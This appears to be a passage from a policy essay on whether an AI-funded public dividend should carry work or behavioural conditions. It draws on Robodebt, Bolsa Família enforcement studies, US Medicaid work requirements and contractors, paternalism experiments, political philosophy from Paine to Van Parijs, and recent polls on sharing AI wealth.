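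The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Tribunal members hearing appeals ruled as early as 2017 that averaging income could not prove a debt, but each decision settled only one person's case, and the government neither appealed nor changed the method. It conceded the point only in late 2019, in a Federal Court case. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

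An official who misunderstands a rule harms only the people whose files she handles, while software that applies the rule incorrectly can harm every recipient on the same day. Software is also easier to correct, because one repair fixes every later decision, but only if officials look for the mistake and are willing to admit it.

### A small error rate in a national programme

Suppose the United States paid a dividend only to adults who worked, studied or cared for someone, and 200 million adults met that condition. If officials wrongly refused 5 percent of them, 10 million people would lose money they were entitled to. If the annual dividend were $1,000, they would lose a total of $10 billion a year.

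The table shows how the number changes with the error rate. The third column assumes two checks a year, as Medicaid will have, and that a mistake in one check doesn't affect the chance of a mistake in the next. If the same people fail both times, the figures are closer to those in the second column. The last column assumes that everyone refused in a single check appeals, that each appeal takes an official one hour, and that a full-time official works 1,800 hours a year.

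| Error rate per check | Wrongly refused in one check | Wrongly refused at least once in two checks | Full-time officials needed for appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 400,000 | 110 |
| 1% | 2 million | 4 million | 1,100 |
| 5% | 10 million | 19.5 million | 5,600 |

An error rate of 5 percent would probably be lower than Arkansas's. A national dividend would also cover tens of millions of salaried employees, whose work is easy to confirm from payroll records, so its average error rate could be well below 5 percent. The errors would then be concentrated among carers, casual workers and people who are ill, many of whom have little other income.

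For a large dividend, accuracy matters much more than the cost of a check. In the earlier example, where each unpaid person costs society $5,000, the condition had to produce about $12,580 of value for each additional person who complied. If AI made checking free, that figure would fall only to about $12,080. If checking still cost $30 a person but officials stopped wrongly refusing people, it would fall to about $8,830.

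The simplest way to reduce wrongful refusals is to pay people unless the government has evidence that they failed the condition. This would have protected most of Robodebt's victims. But the government would rarely have such evidence about carers, volunteers and many of the self-employed, so it would pay almost everyone in these groups who claimed to have complied.

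## Who gains power from setting and enforcing the conditions

If a dividend depends on caring for someone or studying, the people who check these conditions can stop a payment by deciding that a carer's diary is false or that a course does not count. Administrative capture occurs when people use this power for their own benefit. Politicians may relax enforcement to win votes, officials may stretch vague rules, and contractors may earn more as the state orders more checks. Governments may also add conditions once they have the staff and software to enforce them. The evidence of capture is strongest for politicians.

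### Penalties and elections in Brazil

*The Political Economy of Program Enforcement* (Brollo, Kaufmann and La Ferrara, 2017) studies Bolsa Família, which then paid about 14 million poor Brazilian families if their children attended at least 85 percent of school days each month. A family received a warning the first time it failed to meet this condition. After the second failure, the government withheld the money for 30 days and then paid it. The family lost 60 days of benefits after the third failure and another 60 after the fourth, and the fifth ended the payments.

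Families learned of a penalty when they collected their money, on a date set by the last digit of a randomly assigned identity number. In October 2008, families with numbers ending in 1 to 5 found out in the week before the second round of the mayoral elections, and the rest found out in the week after. By chance, some postcode areas had more families who found out before the vote.

The candidate from President Lula's coalition did worse in those areas. When 10 percent of an area's recipient families got their warnings before the vote instead of after it, the candidate's vote share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent range from almost zero to 1.9. For warnings that also held back or cancelled money, the drop was about 1.5 points (0.4 to 2.6). Strict enforcement might have won some votes from taxpayers and families who complied, but it lost more votes than it won. Mayors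 from outside the coalition did not clearly lose votes, so voters apparently blamed the national government. The result comes from only 18 cities.

Brollo and colleagues then looked at whether mayors responded to this risk. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so they compared towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly lost the previous election, leaving a new mayor who could run again, with towns where the sitting mayor had narrowly won and was serving a final term. Among mayors from the president's coalition, the share of families warned in the election year was 0.6 percentage points lower, or about a fifth lower, under those who could run again. Among other mayors there was no clear difference. In the year before the election, the gap among coalition mayors was about half as large and could be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the gap differed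 between the two years.

The leniency seems to have come from the schools. In towns where the mayor could run again, the ministry penalised about the same share of reported families as elsewhere, and principals did not excuse a larger share of absences. But schools there reported about a quarter fewer pupils as falling below the attendance limit. This gap was clear only in towns where many recipients attended schools with politically appointed principals. Brollo and colleagues infer from official records that schools falsified attendance, but they had no independent count of who was in class.

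Families who kept their money because of lenient enforcement may have been glad, but the leniency probably reduced school attendance. Penalties had led families to send their children to school more often, and *Learning about the Enforcement of Conditional Welfare Programs* (La Ferrara, Kaufmann and Brollo) found that attendance also rose among those children's classmates.

The study found no sign that mayors used the rule against their opponents or changed how many families received payments. A newer study, *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers*, found that voters punished removals from Bolsa Família in 2013 more clearly than they had rewarded an earlier expansion, which suggests why politicians would hesitate to take money away.

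Dishonest enforcement is also hard to detect. Neighbours may notice when a rich family collects money meant for the poor, but they cannot see a false entry in a school register. Brollo and colleagues suggest concentrating audits around elections. A work or care condition on an AI dividend would create many more records that neighbours cannot check, including some about what people do in their own homes.

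### Vague rules and official discretion

In 2025 Arkansas asked for federal permission to judge whether people on Medicaid were "on track" towards personal health and economic goals. According to *Medicaid Demonstrations* (2025), a report by GAO, the federal government's auditor, the state might have considered income, job history, education, time on the programme, whether a dependent child lived in the household and "other criteria". People cannot work out in advance whether they comply with such a rule. The state would have offered coaching to people who were not on track, and those who refused to take part in workforce development would have lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year.

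Officials can also use discretion to protect people. KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* found in early 2026 that most states were choosing less restrictive versions of the Medicaid work requirement, while seven planned to start early or to check compliance more strictly than the law requires. Georgia stopped suspending people who missed their monthly reports, and that pause was still in place in July 2025. However, a stricter official can end this kind of leniency without any change in the law.

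### What contractors earn from checking

Most American states pay private companies to build and run the systems used to decide who qualifies for Medicaid. KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law* reports that the companies' price estimates for adapting these systems to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act in five states total at least $45.6 million. The estimates cover the Act's work requirements and other changes.

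| State | Company | Estimated price | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | $20 million | Work requirement and other Medicaid changes |
| Illinois | Deloitte | $12 million | Mostly changes under the new law |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | $10.2 million | Medicaid work requirement and food-stamp changes |
| Vermont | Optum | $1.8 million | New limits on health coverage |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million | First round of changes |

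In March 2025 Accenture estimated that a work requirement designed by Iowa's legislators would cost up to $7 million. By July, after the federal law added other changes, the estimate was $20.3 million. The federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of developing such systems, so Iowa would pay about $2 million, which gives it little reason to bargain hard or choose a simpler rule.

Georgia's work requirement comes closer to capture. GAO reports that contractors received $45.1 million of the $50.8 million spent on changing the eligibility system. Most of the scheme's administrative money probably went to a single firm, under an existing contract that it had won competitively. The firm helped the state develop the scheme before federal approval, then designed and built the system changes, and later helped monitor the results. State officials told the auditors they saw no conflict of interest.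 ProPublica reports that Deloitte, which built and managed the programme, also won a $10.7 million contract to advertise it when fewer than 2 percent of eligible people had enrolled.

Companies that sell data can earn money from every eligibility check. Equifax owns The Work Number, a payroll database. A survey in the National Health Law Program's *Got Your (Work) Number* (2025) found that 33 states used it for Medicaid applications and 39 for renewals. The LPE Project, which opposes means testing, points out that the new law doubled how often states must check many people's incomes, and so how often they must pay Equifax. On an investor call transcribed by AlphaStreet, the company called agencies' preparations for the stricter rules "a very encouraging sign" for its government business. Equifax (2026) later announced government agreements worth about $300 million a year, signed in the first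 half of 2026, though this figure is not limited to work requirements.

Competition does not always restrain prices. *How Shaq's Company Piggybacked Onto a $16M Medicaid Contract* (Liss, 2026) describes how companies legally avoid the usual bidding by joining a contract that another state has already negotiated. One of them is SteadyIQ, an income-checking firm in which the former basketball player Shaquille O'Neal has invested.

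A firm can also keep its contracts despite poor work. Liss and Pradhan (2026) report in *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* that Deloitte dominates this market, although errors in systems it runs can deprive eligible people of coverage. Three senators have asked CMS to set tougher standards for such contractors.

The companies have made some concessions. Ten Medicaid vendors pledged $600 million in discounted and free services to help states apply the work requirements (Fierce Healthcare, *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*). The discounts run through 2028. Vermont could not use Optum's discount because it applied to a product that would have required the state to move to a new system.

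The evidence here does not prove that contractors caused Congress to adopt work requirements. Their fees are small compared with what governments save by covering fewer people. Wisconsin expects that about 63,000 adults could lose Medicaid under the work requirement, which would save $532.6 million a year. The related system changes cost about $6 million. A finance ministry would have a similar financial incentive to refuse people a dividend, even if civil servants did all the checking.

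### How conditions spread

Congress did not require Medicaid recipients to work in the programme's first 60 years. In 2018 the federal government invited states to test work requirements, and it later approved 13 schemes. Courts or a later administration stopped most of them. By June 2025 only Georgia's was running, but in July Congress extended work requirements to most of the country. The same law ended exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had been in foster care from the food-stamp work requirement.

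Shared software makes this expansion easier. Many states use a single system for Medicaid and food stamps, so a tool that checks working hours for one programme can serve the other. Kentucky began changing its combined system within days of the law's signing, and some of the food-stamp changes took effect almost immediately.

This history shows that conditions can spread, but not that existing systems caused the spread, since the politicians who passed the law wanted work requirements anyway. Conditions can also become easier to meet. In April 2025 Georgia asked to replace monthly reports with yearly ones and to count caring for children under six toward the work requirement.

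### Living on a payment that someone can stop

The danger would be greater if people depended on the dividend for most of their income. Even Bolsa Família provided only about 40 percent of the income of a poor family with three children.

Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing AI wealth by how much control over capital they give to citizens. Under a universal basic income, people's only control is their vote for the politicians who tax and regulate the companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it receives dividends wherever a company moves. If people own shares themselves, they can vote as shareholders and collect dividends without relying on the state. The most extreme version would also give each citizen a switch that could shut down some of the machines. Trammell and Ho include this version to illustrate the principle, and they warn of "immense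 risks" if a government did it badly.

Power would shift from workers who can strike to whoever can cut off the payments. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because factory owners and governments needed workers, who could organise more easily once they lived in cities and could read. If machines did all the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing. People could still vote, but they could no longer back up their votes by refusing to work.

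Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour the market values little, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. The arrangement can sustain itself because taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who stops contributing. The example of pensioners is encouraging but may not apply to AI windfall gains. Most voters expect to grow old themselves, and many pensioners paid contributions for decades. Pensions also rely on taxes from people who still work and could still strike.

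A behavioural condition would make this dependence more dangerous for individuals. A government can cut an unconditional dividend only by cutting it for everyone or openly excluding a group. With a condition, an official can stop one person's payment by rejecting a timesheet, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the decision was honest. Someone with no income besides a $12,000 dividend would have much more to fear from organising a protest than someone who earns $60,000 and risks losing a $1,000 dividend.

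### If AI systems decided what to reward

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei considered how people might live once AI is so cheap and capable that human work has little economic value. He thought a large basic income might be only a small part of the answer. Another possibility he raised was an economy run by AI systems, which would distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He offered this as speculation, said that all such ideas have many possible problems, and warned of exploitative outcomes.

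If an AI system chose which behaviour to reward, the condition would have no fixed content. People at least know what an 80-hour rule requires, but an AI system might reward kindness one year and scientific curiosity the next. People would try to guess what it would reward and might avoid anything that could count against them.

Somebody would also have to choose the values the AI system applies. If the company that trained the system chose them, its staff would in effect decide how everyone else should live. A legislature could choose them, but a law requiring the system to reward "contribution" would leave most of the decisions to the system. People's values also conflict, for example over whether a parent should stay at home, so basing a rule on them means choosing between them.

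Amodei argues for using AI in the courts because it can make "broad, fuzzy judgements" repeatably, and because researchers could examine a system for hidden bias in ways that are impossible with a human judge. AI might likewise make decisions about the conditions more consistent than those of thousands of officials, but it can also apply an unfair rule consistently.

The same essay has a safer idea, an AI system that helps people follow confusing government rules and get everything the law entitles them to. Such a system would work for the claimant and could reduce wrongful refusals without deciding what anyone deserves.

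### Capture without conditions

Politics would still influence payments without conditions. Alaska's politicians bargain over the size of the state's unconditional dividend almost every year. A government could also announce an increase shortly before an election, and several studies that Brollo and colleagues cite find that cash transfers win votes for the politicians in power.

Eligibility rules can do harm even when no official checks anyone's behaviour. A 2025 US law ended Medicaid eligibility for refugees, people granted asylum and some survivors of trafficking or domestic violence. Groups that can't vote, such as recent immigrants, are the easiest to exclude in this way.

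The public can see changes to the amount, payment date or eligibility rules, and these affect many people at once. A condition also makes it possible to treat individuals differently, which is much harder to see.

### Safeguards

A legislature can write the conditions into statute, including what counts as proof and the maximum penalty, so that officials cannot invent new requirements. It can also make each condition expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it. But a later legislature can change the statute, and Alaska's courts did not treat the dividend formula in state law as a guarantee of payment. A clear rule also does not ensure honest records. Brazil set the same 85 percent attendance requirement everywhere, and schools apparently evaded it by misreporting who had attended.

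Independent trustees could set the amount and oversee the checks, which might reassure people who distrust politicians. They would need long, staggered terms so that one government couldn't appoint them all. The trustees should also forbid a firm that helps design a condition from building the system or judging the results. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the federal government count administrative costs when it approves state experiments with Medicaid. The government disagreed, and it approved Georgia's scheme in 2020 without requiring an estimate.

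Automatic payment on a fixed schedule gives officials fewer decisions to abuse. In Brazil, each family's identity number determined when it heard about a penalty, so nobody could delay the news to supporters until after the election. A dividend agency could likewise use a lottery to choose whom to audit.

People should also be able to appeal before their payments stop. The US Supreme Court required this for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. Suppose 1,000 people appeal the loss of $1,000 a month, hearings take three months, and 400 of them win. Paying everyone in the meantime gives $1.8 million to the 600 who lose. Suspending everyone's payments instead withholds $1.2 million owed to the 400 who win, and some of them may fall behind on rent before they win.

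Personal ownership of shares offers the most protection against an individual official, who would have to take someone's property instead of withholding a payment. It protects less against companies, which can withhold dividends or issue shares without votes, and legislatures, which can tax the income heavily. Millions of small shareholders would also struggle to act together, which is one reason Trammell and Ho think a public fund might manage the shares more cheaply. People in urgent need of money might sell their shares and lose the protection. A ban on sales could prevent this, but it would also have to cover borrowing against the shares.

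## Paternalism, ownership and the duty to contribute

A ban on selling dividend shares would protect people from their own hasty decisions, but a government would have to justify overruling them. Behavioural conditions also need a justification. Some defenders say that a condition is good for the recipient. Others say that the public owns the money and may attach rules to it, or that anyone who takes a share of what society produces owes something in return. These reasons support different conditions. For example, someone who thinks that surfers owe their neighbours some work need not care whether the work benefits the surfers.

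### Steering people for their own good

*What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) follows the philosopher Gerald Dworkin in calling a restriction paternalistic only if whoever imposes it believes it benefits the people it restricts. By this definition, a work requirement is paternalistic if legislators think a job would make recipients healthier or happier, but not if they only want to spend less.

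A schooling condition mostly protects the child, not the parent who collects the money. The government overrules the parent's judgement on behalf of someone too young to decide. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed restricting adults for their own good, made an exception for children. The condition in Burkina Faso is easy to defend on this ground because it got girls into school whom unconditional cash had not. A rule that makes a 45-year-old take a training course protects only that person, unless it also saves other people money.

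The case for steering adults often starts from a fear that they would waste the cash. A senior official in Nicaragua, for example, worried that husbands would take the payments from their wives and spend them on alcohol. Evans and Popova (2014), in *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods*, tested this fear with 44 estimates from 19 studies in ten low- and middle-income countries. Use of alcohol and tobacco fell or did not change in 36 of the estimates, and 12 of the falls were statistically significant. Only two estimates showed a significant rise, and both are doubtful. In Indonesia, spending fell after the first payment and rose slightly after the second, and in Peru, one statistical method showed a rise and another a fall. The published article (Evans and Popova 2017) pooled the results and found that spending fell by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. It fell with both conditional and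 unconditional transfers.

People in poor countries usually spend more on alcohol and tobacco as their incomes rise, so something must have offset the income effect. Evans and Popova suggest three reasons: officials often told families to spend the money on their children, many programmes paid women, and schooling conditions made other spending more attractive. A dividend sent to every adult without a message might not have the same result. Recipients may also under-report their drinking to interviewers.

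Even if people did waste the money, a work requirement would be an odd remedy, because someone who works 20 hours a week can spend a dividend on drink as easily as anyone else. The fear of waste is a reason to restrict what people buy.

### Parents who preferred a condition

Some people want a condition on their own money. *The Schooling Decision* (Bursztyn and Coffman, 2012) describes a 2009 experiment with poor parents around Brasília who already received R$120 a month (about $60) if their child, aged about 14, attended 85 percent of school days. Each parent chose 25 times between this payment and unconditional payments of up to R$180. One parent in 20 had one of their choices put into effect for four months.

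In the main group of 60 parents, 82 percent chose to keep their payment conditional rather than receive a larger unconditional one. Most of them did so even when the unconditional payment was R$180. On average, parents gave up at least R$37 a month, or more than 6 percent of their household's other income.

The parents seem to have been paying for information about their children's attendance. Many left home early to work or look for work, and only 7 percent of the children travelled to school with a parent. Nearly 16 percent of the children admitted missing school that year because they did not want to go, but only 9 percent of parents knew of such an absence. Under the conditional programme, parents would find out about serious truancy because the money would stop.

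The researchers first offered a second group of about 50 parents a free text message on any day their child missed school. Only about 20 percent then paid to keep the condition, or 34 percent after adjustment for differences between the families. In a third group, the researchers promised not to tell the child if the payment became unconditional. Demand for the condition fell about as far, since these parents could take the larger payment and let the child believe the old rule still applied. Parents evidently wanted the condition in order to influence the child rather than to discipline themselves or a spouse.

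Fifty-four percent of the children also said they would give up money to keep the condition, although their answers had no consequences. Bursztyn and Coffman think the children expected their parents to reward them for going to school, and 93 percent of parents said they gave such rewards.

The experiment measured parents' choices, not whether their children went to school. All the parents had lived with the condition, and nobody received text messages without also receiving cash. The experiment still suggests that a government can give parents most of what they value in a schooling condition by telling them when their children miss school, without withholding money from anyone.

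A dividend agency can't notify a parent when an adult skips a training course, but it could let adults set conditions for themselves, for instance by holding back part of the payment until they finish a course they have chosen. This would help people who distrust their own willpower without imposing conditions on anyone else.

### Why people restrict others

Voters and legislators who impose a condition may be right about what recipients need, or they may just want others to live as they do. Ambuehl and colleagues studied this in Cologne with 303 people who decided which options a stranger could choose from. In one set, the options were €15 in six months; €2 immediately plus €9 in six months; or €4 immediately plus €2 in six months. The deciders gained nothing from the stranger's choice and could advise against an option without removing it.

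Many deciders removed options anyway. Across four such sets, they removed the least patient option 33 percent of the time and the most patient one 5 percent of the time. About 38 percent of deciders never removed anything, and those who did generally believed they were helping.

The deciders became slightly stricter when the researchers postponed every payment by a week, so that no reward was immediate. This suggests that they were not worried about immediate rewards tempting people into choices they regret, which is a reason economists often give for such restrictions. Deciders who were patient with their own money imposed more patience on others, and people wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they would themselves. Their political opinions showed the same pattern, with light drinkers keener than heavy drinkers to raise alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

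The deciders gave some weight to how strangers felt about their own impatience. They imposed less patience on strangers who said they were content with being impatient than on those who said their impatience made them unhappy.

An experiment with only a few euros at stake cannot show how legislators think about work. But people who write work requirements usually have careers they value, and they may overestimate how much a routine job would help someone else. They could still be right, so a requirement should be judged by whether the required activity helps. Training trials in rich countries give little support for a general requirement on adults. Conditions that protect children, or that adults choose for themselves, meet that test more easily.

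### Paine's ground-rent

People who debate what is good for recipients usually assume that the state owns the money and is deciding how to give it away. Thomas Paine rejected that assumption in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96. He argued that nobody made the earth, so in its natural state it belonged to everyone. Farmers made it perhaps ten times as valuable and were entitled to the value they added. But nobody can separate an improvement from the soil beneath it, so the owners of the improvements ended up with the soil as well, and everyone else lost their inheritance.

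Paine concluded that every landowner owes the community a ground-rent. He proposed collecting it mainly by taking a tenth of people's property when they died. The fund would pay everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from 50. The £15 was about two-thirds of an average yearly wage in England, according to Allègre's *Should Parasites Own a Share of Paradise?* (2024).

Paine called the payment "not charity but a right", and rich people would have received it too. On this view the payment compensates people for a loss, which makes a behavioural condition hard to defend. Similarly, a council that takes part of someone's garden for a road pays the owner whether or not they have a job.

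AI companies also build on things they did not make, including centuries of science and the writing, pictures and software their models learned from. By Paine's reasoning, they may keep the value they add but owe rent for the rest. Jay Chaudhary makes a different argument in the Capita essay *The New Commons* (2025). Chaudhary expects the greatest wealth to come from AI systems that improve themselves with little human direction, and concludes that no person or company can justly claim all of it. The essay compares this wealth to Alaska's oil.

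Both arguments have gaps. Training a model on an encyclopaedia doesn't stop others from using it, whereas fencing a field keeps others out. The people who wrote the training material may still lose if the model competes with them for work, but that harm is different from losing land. Chaudhary also has to explain why self-improving machines are special, since the owner of an orchard owns the apples even if nobody tends the trees.

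Paine's second argument fits AI better. He argued that a person alone on an island could never become rich, so everyone who accumulates wealth owes part of it back to society. This applies to data centres and chips as much as to text. But it shows only that the companies owe society as a whole, not that each person owns an equal share, so a government could spend what they owe on hospitals.

The idea of a common inheritance is also hard to reconcile with a national dividend, because the knowledge behind AI came from all over the world and it is unclear why only Americans should receive the rent. If the payment is literally a royalty, as Talarico's phrase "royalty checks" suggests, a prolific author should get more than a newborn child.

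### What co-owners may decide

Even if the fund belongs to everyone, its co-owners can make rules for it. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, for example, required a diploma for early payment from the trust fund. How far such rules may go depends on what each person owns.

Shareholders can vote for directors who reinvest all the profit, but they generally cannot restrict a dividend to shareholders who have jobs, because shares of the same class carry the same rights. If citizens owned an AI fund in this way, a majority could set the amount and the payment date and require everyone to register, but could not cancel one person's share because she was idle. A delay like the Cherokee one is a harder case, since nobody loses the money permanently.

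If the fund is instead public property, like a park or the treasury, the majority may spend it on anything lawful, including a conditional programme. Alaska's dividend is legally closer to this kind of property, since legislators decide each year how much to pay. Calling citizens "owners" therefore rules out conditions only if the law gives each of them an individual claim.

Allègre thinks that common ownership gives people even less, because it creates a right to use the shared resource but no right to the income that others earn from it. A villager may graze her cow on the common, but she cannot demand milk from her neighbours' cows. For AI, this would mean giving everyone access to models or computing power instead of a cheque, as Altman has suggested. The difference between access and income would shrink if AI systems could earn money by themselves, because anyone with access could then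 collect what a system earned.

### Surfers and the people who feed them

The philosopher John Rawls thought that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. This raised the question of whether people who are poor because they prefer leisure count as badly off. In a 1988 footnote quoted in *Why Surfers Should Not Matter* (2023), Rawls wrote that people who surf all day at Malibu "must find a way to support themselves" and have no claim on public funds. He proposed treating their extra leisure as a good that makes up for their missing income.

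In *Why Surfers Should Be Fed* (1991), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued for an unconditional basic income on the ground that the state should not favour one way of life over another. He illustrated his view with two characters, Crazy and Lazy, who own equal halves of an island. Crazy wants to farm all of it, so he rents Lazy's half for $10,000 a year, and Lazy lives on the rent and surfs. Lazy has given up land that Crazy wanted and takes nothing that Crazy could have produced without it. A basic income financed from land, natural resources and the products of past generations would work like Lazy's rent. According to *Who Exploits Who* (2024), Van Parijs therefore holds that the taxes behind such an income exploit nobody.

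Critics can reply that Lazy never wanted to farm and loses nothing when Crazy farms. If a person has no use for a resource, it is not obvious why others should pay him to leave it alone.

Van Parijs also found that land and similar resources would not pay for an adequate income, so he counted part of people's wages as a shared resource too. If a worker earns $60,000 in a job that an equally able person would do for $45,000, the shared part is the extra $15,000, which the worker receives because jobs are scarce. Birnbaum (2012), in *Jobs as Gifts*, observes that Van Parijs's case for the highest sustainable basic income depends heavily on this controversial step. A government with a large enough AI windfall might not need this step, because it could finance the payments from profits. But the island argument covers only the part of those profits that comes from inherited or natural resources,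 and engineers and investors who are alive today created some of the rest.

In a 1997 article that Allègre quotes, the British political theorist Stuart White argued that citizens who willingly take a generous share of what society produces must make "a decent productive contribution" in return, in proportion to their abilities. He added that this duty applies only if economic institutions first offer fair opportunities to contribute and fair rewards for doing so.

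The economist and philosopher Karl Widerquist used the proviso to argue against White's conclusion. As Allègre recounts, Widerquist accepts that an unconditional income may let some people live off the work of others. But he thinks employers exploit workers on a far larger scale, because people without property must work or starve. An unconditional income would let them refuse bad jobs and so reduce exploitation overall.

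White's principle also applies to generous shares, and a first AI dividend might not be generous. At $20 an hour, $1,000 is 50 hours' pay, but a rule of 80 hours a month requires 960 hours a year. A duty to give something back for $1,000 could hardly require that much, though for $12,000 it might require several hundred hours.

### When few people's work is needed

A duty to contribute assumes that someone needs the contribution. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, making people work would take up their time without benefiting the people they supposedly owe. Capita argues that the moral logic of tying income to paid work no longer holds once paid work is scarce.

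Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, doubts that this will happen. She imagines a factory with 100 workers whose owner can buy robots that halve the time each worker needs to make a shoe. The owner could halve the working day, dismiss half the staff, or keep everyone and make twice as many shoes. The last option earns the most if the extra shoes sell. She adds that American workers became about five times as productive after 1947, while full-time employees still reported working 40 hours or more a week. But in her example a person has to finish every shoe. If robots could also finish the shoes, the owner would have no reason to keep the workers, however high the demand for shoes.

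A duty to contribute could require people to be willing to work, whether or not they have a job. In 1918 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a small unconditional income that would cover necessities, with a higher income for anyone prepared to do useful work. As Allègre describes the plan, people who were ill or could not find a job would still have received the higher income, because it depended on their willingness. Such a rule protects people whom AI has displaced, but officials would find it difficult to judge whether someone is sincerely willing to work when no job is available.

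Sperling and Atkinson would count care and community service as contributions, since people may still need these from each other when they no longer need each other's paid work. This fits reciprocity better than compulsory job applications do, because somebody benefits. But many people already do this work without being told to, and those who could not document it would lose money despite meeting their obligation.

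### Why shareholders would be exempt

A work condition on a dividend would also treat two groups of owners differently. The Sanders bill would split each large AI company equally between the public fund and private shareholders. An heir who had never worked could collect from the private half without meeting a work requirement, while a laid-off programmer might have to report her hours to collect from the public half.

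Defenders of the condition can say that shareholders have already contributed by saving and taking risks, which is true of a founder or someone who invested wages, but not of an heir. They can also say that the heir's money is private property while the dividend is a public benefit. But according to Paine's argument, part of the heir's money was never rightfully private, so this reply assumes an answer to the disputed question of who owns it.

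White's principle, if used consistently, would apply to the heir too. A government could act on it by taxing inheritances, as Paine proposed, which is much simpler than checking whether each shareholder works. Critics of unearned income can also reach the opposite conclusion to Van Parijs, who would extend to everyone the freedom that people with property already have. Thomas (2020), in *Full Employment, Unconditional Basic Income, and the Keynesian Critique of Rentier Capitalism*, objects to an economy in which owners live off their property, and would prefer the state to offer a job to anyone who needs one rather than pay a basic income.

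Reciprocity therefore supports a limited condition. A government can ask people who have a real opportunity to contribute and receive a substantial payment to do something that others need, provided that the law makes a similar demand of people who live on inherited wealth. Allègre agrees with White on the principle but would enforce it lightly. He would pay people first, presume that they are contributing, and penalise them only when they obviously are not.

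## What the public will accept and keep

The popularity of a condition doesn't show whether the contribution it requires is fair. A rule is legitimate in principle if lawmakers adopt it by a fair procedure and can justify it to the people who must follow it. Measured support is only the share of people who say yes to a particular question on a particular day. If most people wanted to stop the dividends of a small, disliked group, a poll would show high support for a rule that nobody could justify to that group.

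Support still matters, because voters can elect a government that abolishes the dividend. Defenders of behavioural conditions often say that taxpayers will pay for other people's income only if recipients do something in return. If they are right, a condition should make a dividend more popular and help it survive changes of government. Surveys can test the effect on popularity, but the evidence on survival comes from the history of a few programmes.

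### Polls about AI wealth and work

In late 2025 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of the machines, and even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. But most did not look forward to a life without jobs. Even among young people and non-voters, who liked the idea more, fewer than 30 percent thought it would be good to be free to pursue their own interests. Respondents preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, although middle-aged people were more evenly split and people who voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more toward a basic income.

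In March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans what the government should prioritise to protect people from AI job losses (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 2026). Creating well-paid jobs was the choice of 54 percent, while 17 percent chose giving people money for their basic needs and 15 percent wanted the government to stay out of it. Harris voters and Trump voters both preferred jobs by more than 35 points. People could pick only one priority, so more than 17 percent might accept payments in addition to jobs.

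A larger survey shows a similar preference. For CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), Blue Rose tested 79 economic policies and gave people short arguments for and against each. Afterwards, 61 still had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than income support, taxes or public ownership.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* asked 1,041 people in 64 countries to choose between two societies in which AI handles most tasks. One guaranteed everyone a job, with shorter hours and better conditions than today, and the other guaranteed everyone an income. People preferred guaranteed jobs by 52 to 39 percent, a result Time covered in *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (early April 2026). In North America the gap was only about 6 points. People who chose jobs mostly talked about purpose and companionship,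 and some feared that idleness would lead to drinking, drugs or crime.

The same people's answers about cash are hard to reconcile. If AI automated many jobs, 57 percent would want free public services for their community, and only 10 percent would want direct cash. But 67 percent said a global AI fund should send cash straight to people, and only 9 percent wanted it to pay for government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. More than half of respondents distrusted their government, and almost half named corruption as a concern about such a fund. People with these worries might also dislike letting officials check whether recipients meet a behavioural condition, but the researchers did not ask about that.

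The sample does not represent any country's population. The researchers recruited people online through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research, and 67 percent were under 35. Most respondents preferred to give more money to fewer people in genuine need when the budget is limited, so their support for cash may not mean they support an equal dividend.

Two American polls from June 2026 asked about sharing AI wealth without mentioning work. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults could tick any of seven policies. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans. Free retraining came next at 37.3 percent, and chance could explain the gap. This format may understate support, because people may tick only their favourites. In another Verasight poll, of 1,690 adults, 69 percent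 wanted AI firms to transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to TechRadar's *The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors*. Support was still 64 percent when people learned that Senator Sanders had proposed it, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026).

Critics of unconditional dividends rely instead on polls about work requirements for welfare. In mid-April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute asked more than 2,000 adults whether people without a disability should have to hold a job or look for one before receiving welfare. Weidinger reported in the Washington Examiner that 75 percent were in favour and 22 percent against. He also pointed to Wisconsin, where almost 80 percent of voters approved a similar ballot measure in 2023.

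### How one person can agree with all of them

These results seem to conflict only if every question is about the same policy. The table shows how much the policies differ.

| Poll | Who would benefit | What they would have to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Workers who lose their jobs to AI | Take a new job, or nothing | 54% for jobs, 17% for money |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Everyone | Work shorter hours, or nothing | 52% for jobs, 39% for income |
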